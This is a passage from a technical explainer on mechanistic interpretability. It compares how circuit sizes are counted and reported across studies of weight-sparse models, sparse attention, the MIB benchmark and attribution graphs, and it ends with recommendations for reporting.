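The head's query is nearly constant. Fixing it at one value throughout the training data did less than a fifth as much damage as setting it to zero.

Each of the docstring circuit's 37 edges connects everything one head writes to everything another head reads through its query, key or value. In GPT-2 small, where each head has 64 channels, an edge of this kind stands for the product of two weight matrices, a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 numbers. An edge in the string-closing circuit, by contrast, is one number. Most of that circuit's calculation can be read from its nine weights, while the docstring circuit's 37 edges show only where information may flow, not what that information is.

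If its nodes were whole heads and MLPs, the string-closing circuit would have about four edges, running from the embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to the head's key and to its value, and from the head to the output. One could therefore report a comparison of nine edges with four or of nine with 37, but only the first compares counts for the same mechanism.

### How typical is the nine-edge circuit?

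Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day, including the time spent removing unnecessary nodes that the search had left in. The published count of 12 nodes is therefore partly the result of manual pruning.

They also counted all the edges between the parts they had interpreted and the rest of the model:

| Task | Parts interpreted | Edges connecting them to the model |
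|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query–key channel, 1 value channel | 41 |
| Remembering a variable's type | 4 query–key channels, 3 value channels | 100 |
| Closing a nested list | 6 channels | 283 |

The string-closing circuit uses nine of its 41 edges, so someone could plausibly find it by reading the weights, without any prompts. Gao and colleagues doubt that this would work for the other two circuits.

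The nested-list circuit is much larger than its simplified diagram. The model has to choose between "]" and "]]". One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole context, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The diagram has seven nodes and four edges. It leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges, and the researchers rescaled two nodes by hand to make up for parts they considered redundant.

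Still, the explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model averages over the context, a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Both the full sparse model and dense models of similar capability made these mistakes on long lists.

### What the sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same capability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little work. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train sparse frontier models.

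When a sparse model's total number of parameters is fixed, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but makes the model less capable. Making the model larger improves both circuit size and capability, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For comparison, GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters.

Such small models might help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark. This suggests that the two models represent the type of mark in related ways, but it doesn't show that the dense model closes strings with nine weights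 or a similarly small number.

### Small circuits that the model may not use

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple stories, this time counting circuit size in nodes. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third task, recognising questions, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

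Drori then tested whether the pruning method can find circuits that the model doesn't use. In the ordinary version of one task, the model completes "when Rita…" with "she" and the same sentence about Leo with "he". In the nonsense version, the right answers are "when" for women and "is" for men. A circuit of about 30 nodes did the nonsense task with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. Learning the nonsense rule would not have helped the model in training, so the pruning method must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

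Another test used sentences with two people of opposite genders, where the pronoun should match the first. A circuit can predict the right pronoun in these sentences by using the gender of either person. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15. On sentences where both people had the same gender, many of these circuits almost always predicted the wrong pronoun, while the full model gave the right one an average probability of 81 per cent. Those circuits were small and accurate on the prompts used to find them, but they worked differently from the model.

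These results don't transfer directly to the nine-edge circuit, because Drori replaced removed activations with zeros, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Zeros usually gave much smaller circuits. With averages, Drori puts the pronoun circuit at around 100 nodes, ten times as many as with zeros, and suspects that the larger circuits may be more faithful. Gao and colleagues also checked that removing their circuits badly damages performance on the tasks, but they acknowledge that averages are an imperfect test. A reader should want to see a circuit tested on new kinds of prompts before treating its size as the size of the mechanism the model uses.

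### Can a single weight be explained?

A circuit of nine weights is easy to understand only if each weight has a clear role. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether individual MLP weights have clear roles, without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places. For example, zeroing one weight changed predictions around words such as "called" and "shouted".

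To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, a recovery of 0.8. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply reduces the increase to 0.009, a recovery of 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applied would recover the full increase without explaining anything.

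| Model | Nonzero weights with a good rule, one new text | Same, reliably across ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but by the stricter measure only about 15 per cent of the nonzero weights sampled from the best model have a reliable short description. The share rises to roughly a quarter among weights with large effects in the sparse models. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Some weights may need several rules, or make sense only together with others, so a low edge count doesn't guarantee a short explanation.

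### Making attention sparse after training

Starting with an ordinary model and making only its attention sparse takes much less compute. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* with GPT-2 small and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Training took one week and two weeks, respectively, on a single H100.

Every link from one token to another in every head has an added gate, which is either open or shut. The probability that it is open depends on the match between query and key. Training reduces the expected number of open gates, as long as the model's loss stays close to a target slightly above the original. In GPT-2, the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 and only 0.22 per cent of the links stayed active, which is fewer than ten per head for a whole 64-token text. In OLMo, the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29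 and 0.44 per cent of the links stayed active.

Draye and colleagues then ranked heads and edges by the effect of ablating each one, and counted how many they had to keep to explain 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. When the task was to copy a sequence of letters, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. On versions of the IOI, greater-than and docstring tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

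An edge here is a link between two tokens in one head, so these counts aren't comparable with the nine weights or the 37 docstring edges. Sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer active links than its dense counterpart, and sparse OLMo about 230 times fewer. If their circuits are at most 97 times smaller, they use a larger share of the active links than the dense circuits do. For each model, the researchers tried ablating with zeros and with averages and reported whichever gave the smaller circuits, so some ratios may compare two different ablations.

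The effect on attribution graphs may be more useful, because those graphs usually don't explain why a head attends to a token. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 and examined the attention behind each edge in ten pruned graphs. Accounting for 90 per cent of an edge's strength took 16.1 times fewer token pairs within heads, and 3.4 times fewer heads, in the sparse model. Computing this took minutes per graph instead of hours.

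On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 per cent of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the dense model. With only five links to examine, the researchers could also trace what caused them. Features for "opposite" and "large" supplied the keys, and features at the last token supplied the queries. The edges of the pruned graph became easier to explain, but it still had 82 features, down from 459.

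On IOI and greater-than, the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 shared only 40 to 50 per cent of their most important heads, so the sparse model's circuits aren't just trimmed versions of the original ones. Head and edge counts from the sparse version apply to a retrained model and can't serve as estimates for the GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues studied.

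## Putting the published sizes on one scale

*MIB*, the 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, makes the fullest attempt at a common measure of circuit size. Some of the methods it ranks return edges, while others return whole components or parts of them, so it needed a measure that covers all of these.

### The weighted edge count

They count edges, but an edge counts in full only if the whole of its source component is in the circuit:

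weighted edge count = sum over the circuit's edges u → v of (dimensions of u in the circuit / all dimensions of u)

Dividing this by the number of edges in the full graph gives the circuit's size as a share. The dimensions are the coordinates of the vector that u writes to the residual stream, 768 of them in GPT-2 small. (The paper calls them neurons, but they aren't the neurons inside an MLP.)

Suppose a component has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit includes 96 of its 768 dimensions. Each edge counts as 96/768, or one-eighth, of an edge, so the component adds 200 × 1/8 = 25 edges to the circuit's size. That is 0.08 per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small.

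The measure counts an eighth of a component's dimensions as an eighth of each of its edges. This is a convenient assumption, but those 96 dimensions might carry almost everything that later components use, or almost nothing.

It also assumes that including a whole component means including all its outgoing edges, which makes a component's size depend on its layer. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer *l* can feed 37 inputs in every later layer, plus the MLP in its own layer and the output, so it has 37 × (11 − *l*) + 2 outgoing edges. A first-layer head therefore counts as 409 edges and a last-layer head as 2, although the first-layer head isn't 200 times harder to explain.

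By this rule, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit count as 3,641 edges and the twelve MLPs that ran alongside them add another 2,454, for a total of 6,095, or 18.8 per cent of the graph. The count still depends on which connections are included. The transcription by Conmy and colleagues keeps only some of each head's connections, so it has 1,041 edges, or 3.2 per cent. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 963 edges. Its versions of the greater-than and docstring circuits have 235 and 24 edges, compared with 262 and 37 in the older transcriptions.

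### Why the benchmark gives no single size

The researchers behind *MIB* didn't want the choice of threshold to affect their rankings, so they test each method at nine sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the full graph. The full model provides a tenth point, where faithfulness is 1 by definition. The two scores mentioned earlier for the shared task are areas on the resulting curve:

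- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best.

Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9 at 20 per cent and 1.2 at 50 per cent. The interval between these sizes adds 0.3 × (0.9 + 1.2)/2 = 0.315 to the CPR and 0.3 × (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.045 to the CMD. Exceeding the full model's performance improves the CPR but worsens the CMD. The CPR suits someone looking for parts that help the model do a task, while the CMD suits someone who also wants the parts that work against the right answer.

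These areas heavily favour large circuits. Raising faithfulness from 0.2 to 0.8 at the 1 per cent size adds 0.0045 to the CPR, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.92 at the 50 per cent size adds 0.008. Random circuits score 0.25 on IOI in GPT-2 small, which is what a method would get if its circuits had zero faithfulness at every size up to 50 per cent.

The scale also starts too high for some circuits. The 1,041-edge circuit in CodeLlama-13B is 0.027 per cent of its graph, below the scale's smallest size of 0.1 per cent. In GPT-2 small, 0.1 per cent is 32 edges, too few to include a whole head from any layer before the last. Circuits of whole components would have been empty at several sizes, so the researchers ran their node-based methods on single dimensions.

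### Benchmark results

The benchmark covers GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. There are four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from a dataset called ARC. Models are scored only on tasks they do well, so GPT-2 small appears only for IOI. In every test, removed edges take their values from corrupted prompts. These are the CMD scores for IOI, where lower is better:

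| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Ablating every edge in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | | |
| EAP, mean values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, corrupted values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Node version of EAP-IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

EAP-IG did best on average across all tasks. Ablating every edge in turn measures each effect exactly, yet it did badly on Qwen. The researchers suggest this is because they used too few prompts, since the method is slow, and because the effects of ablating single edges don't predict the effect of ablating many at once. Every method did poorly on the harder ARC questions, where the best CMD was 0.18.

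The node-based circuits scored badly partly because the size measure counts edges, and each node brings in many of them. These results are therefore only weak evidence that nodes are the wrong unit.

The benchmark also includes a small model with a known circuit, trained to do IOI. On this model, each method is scored on how well it separates the edges in the circuit from the rest, where 1 is perfect. EAP-IG scored 0.71 and EAP with mean values scored 0.78, the reverse of their order in the table. This result comes from only one small model, but it suggests that the method with the most faithful circuits isn't always the best at finding the right edges.

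Three teams entered eight methods in the 2025 shared task. The highest CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small was 2.43, from a team that averaged the scores of three versions of EAP and a run of Edge Pruning. EAP-IG alone scored 1.89 on the same test prompts. The team that scored 2.43 covered only three of the eleven combinations of model and task. Arad and colleagues didn't compare how much computing time the methods took.

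Some of the reported gains are smaller than they look. The results table is labelled as scores on the private test prompts, but its EAP-IG figures match those *MIB* gives for the public prompts. With the private-prompt figures, Nikankin and colleagues' CPR gains on IOI disappear for GPT-2 small (1.89 for both methods) and Qwen (1.71 against 1.73). The gain for Llama remains (2.39 against 2.04).

Arora and colleagues have since reported that RelP, their method for ranking neurons, does better on the benchmark than any other attribution method.

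### Can faithfulness rank circuits of the same size?

A curve of this kind is useful only if the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. Geng and colleagues tested this on four language tasks, with circuits from four search methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size by how often each gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts or, for the greater-than task, how often it gave a valid year. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit that was more faithful by KL divergence did worse on this test.

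The type of ablation had a large effect. Comparing altered versions of the greater-than circuit by faithfulness gave the wrong choice in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the ablation used corrupted values and 53.4 per cent when it used zeros. Restoring some of the model's original signals reversed 96 of the 100 persistent errors tested, which suggests that the replacement values partly caused them.

Some disagreement is reasonable, because a circuit can match the model's probabilities well and still pick a different answer when two answers are almost equally likely. The errors were also usually small with corrupted values. Among the altered versions of published circuits, the preferred circuit matched the model on an average of 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points fewer answers. Still, a small gap between two curves isn't enough to conclude that one method is better.

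Two circuits that make up the same share of a model can also describe different things. Li and Subramani built circuits from the top 10 per cent of heads and MLPs, and others from the top 10 per cent of MLP neurons. The circuits of heads and MLPs were mostly general machinery. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from prompt to prompt. Neurons that recurred in at least half the prompts typically made up 3.9 per cent of a single prompt's circuit, compared with 88.6 per cent for heads and MLPs.

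### Sizes that the scale can't convert

Attribution graphs don't fit this scale because they have no fixed total to divide by. Each prompt has its own full graph, made up of the features active on that prompt. Edges in these graphs also merge routes through attention heads that the benchmark would count separately.

The formula has no rule for how to count features from an auxiliary network, or for error nodes. In Pythia-70M, each autoencoder has 32,768 features for a vector of 512 dimensions. One feature could count as the whole component, because it can write to all 512 dimensions, or as 1/32,768 of the component, because it is one feature among many.

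Single weights are too fine a unit for this scale. The nine-weight circuit for closing a string would have to be redrawn with whole heads and MLPs, which would hide what makes it easy to read.

Converting sizes to percentages doesn't solve these problems. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted three kinds of graph from models trained to choose the next step of a proof. Each kind has its own set of possible nodes, so Sheng and Fu compare percentages only between graphs of the same kind.

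### The collected sizes

The table lists the main sizes from the sections above. Rows with the same letter use the same unit and the same kind of test, so their sizes can be compared if the scores are taken into account. Rows without a letter match no other row. A blank cell means the value is missing or doesn't apply.

| Group | Source | Model | Behaviour | Unit | Size | Full graph | Threshold or rule | Ablation | Faithfulness or other score |
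|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | IOI | Heads | 26 | 144 | By hand | Mean | 0.46 logits from model |
| A | Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | IOI | Heads | 13 | 144 | By hand | Mean | 0.1 logits from model |
| | Hanna, Liu and Variengien | GPT-2 small | Greater-than | Heads and MLPs | 11 | 156 | By hand | Corrupted | 72.7%; model 81.7% |
| | Conmy and colleagues | GPT-2 small | IOI | Edges | 1,041 | 32,923 | Transcribed | Corrupted | Logit difference 3.24; model 4.11 |
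| | Conmy and colleagues | GPT-2 small | IOI | Edges | 443 | 32,923 | τ = 0.00398 | Corrupted | |
| | Conmy and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Greater-than | Edges | 68 | 32,923 | τ = 0.01585 | Corrupted | |
| B | Conmy and colleagues | Four-layer model | Docstring | Edges | 37 | 1,377 | Transcribed | Corrupted | Logit difference −1.6; model 0.48 |
| B | Conmy and colleagues | Four-layer model | Docstring | Edges | 98 | 1,377 | τ = 0.067 | Corrupted | Logit difference 0.32; model 0.48 |
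| B | Conmy and colleagues | Four-layer model | Docstring | Edges | 258 | 1,377 | τ = 0.005 | Corrupted | Logit difference 0.58; model 0.48 |
| C | Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov | GPT-2 small | Greater-than, sequences | Edges | 200 | 32,491 | Smallest that passed | Corrupted | At least 85% |
| C | Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov | GPT-2 small | Capitals | Edges | 300 | 32,491 | Smallest that passed | Corrupted | At least 85% |
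| D | Zhang and colleagues, Edge Pruning | GPT-2 small | IOI | Edges | 256–268 | 32,491 | Smallest that passed | | At least 85% |
| D | Zhang and colleagues, EAP-IG | GPT-2 small | IOI | Edges | 6,498 | 32,491 | Smallest that passed | | At least 85% |
| E | Elimadi | GPT-2 small, ordinary training | IOI | Edges | 4,000 | 32,491 | Smallest that passed | Corrupted | At least 90% |
| E | Elimadi | GPT-2 small, adversarial training | IOI | Edges | 1,000 | 32,491 | Smallest that passed | Corrupted | At least 90% |
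| F | Bhaskar and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B | Boolean expressions, instruction | Edges | 1,041 | 3,872,820 | Target sparsity | Corrupted | Same answer on 90.00% |
| F | Bhaskar and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B | Boolean expressions, few-shot | Edges | 1,464 | 3,872,820 | Target sparsity | Corrupted | Same answer on 91.25% |
| G | Punzo and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Person or thing | Edges, no q/k/v split | 1,342 | 11,611 | Smallest that passed | | At least 85% |
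| G | Punzo and colleagues | Qwen 3 4B | Person or thing | Edges, no q/k/v split | 12,017 | 689,599 | Smallest that passed | | At least 85% |
| H | Wu and Barez, EAP-IG | Llama, 1 billion parameters | One exam question | Edges | 200,000 | 386,713 | Preset size | | 0.6 on average |
| H | Wu and Barez, best of ten | Llama, 1 billion parameters | One exam question | Edges | 5,000 | 386,713 | Preset size | | 0.6 on average |
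| I | Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Copying letters | Heads | 61 | 144 | 90% of preference | Zero or mean | 90% |
| I | Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 small, sparse attention | Copying letters | Heads | 9 | 144 | 90% of preference | Zero or mean | 90% |
| | Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Agreement across a clause | Features and error nodes | 86 | | Node threshold | | 0.21 |
| | Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement | MLP neurons | About 200 | 458,752 per position | Top scores | Mean | Nearly 1 |
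| | Shilov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Word after "an" | MLP neurons | 6 | 86,016 in six layers | | | KL divergence 0.053 |
| J | Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | One acronym | Graph nodes | 55 | | 80% of influence | None | Completeness 0.70 |
| J | Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | One acronym | Graph nodes | 236 | | 95% of influence | None | Completeness 0.87 |
| | Gao and colleagues | Weight-sparse model | Closing a string | Weights | 9 | | Target loss, then by hand | Mean | Loss 0.15 |

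Each lettered group contains only one paper. Groups C and D come closest to being comparable because they share the same model, total and 85 per cent threshold. But the thresholds are equivalent only if both papers used the same score and the same kind of corrupted prompt.

### What a paper should report

Sheng and Fu recommend that papers state which graph they report, the extraction rule, the threshold, how they scored parts and broke ties, and whether queries and keys are separate nodes. They also ask for a random baseline and control tests. When they compared the ten most important heads in two models, the overlap fell from 0.67 to 0.03 when they broke ties at random instead of choosing whichever head came first in the list.

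For a circuit's size to be usable, a paper should give at least the following:

1. The raw count, its unit and the total for the full graph, all counted by the same rules. These rules include the q/k/v split, token positions and edges from the embedding.
2. Everything that kept running during the test but isn't in the count, such as MLPs, attention heads or error terms.
3. How the search decided when to stop. If the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that passed, they should list the sizes they tried.
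4. The prompts, the ablation and the score, with results for the circuit, the full model and the fully ablated model on prompts that played no part in the search.
5. Faithfulness at a few smaller and larger sizes, and how much the size varies between samples of prompts or repeated runs.
6. A file listing the circuit's nodes and edges, so that other people can recount it in their own units.

Most of this fits in a few lines. For the transcribed IOI circuit, the core of it would be:

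Converting a circuit of 26 attention heads, found by hand in GPT-2 small, to edges and including all twelve MLPs gives 1,041 of the model's 32,923 edges. Both counts treat query, key and value inputs separately but do not distinguish token positions. On 50 prompts from one template, with removed edges set to their values on corrupted prompts, the circuit has a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model.
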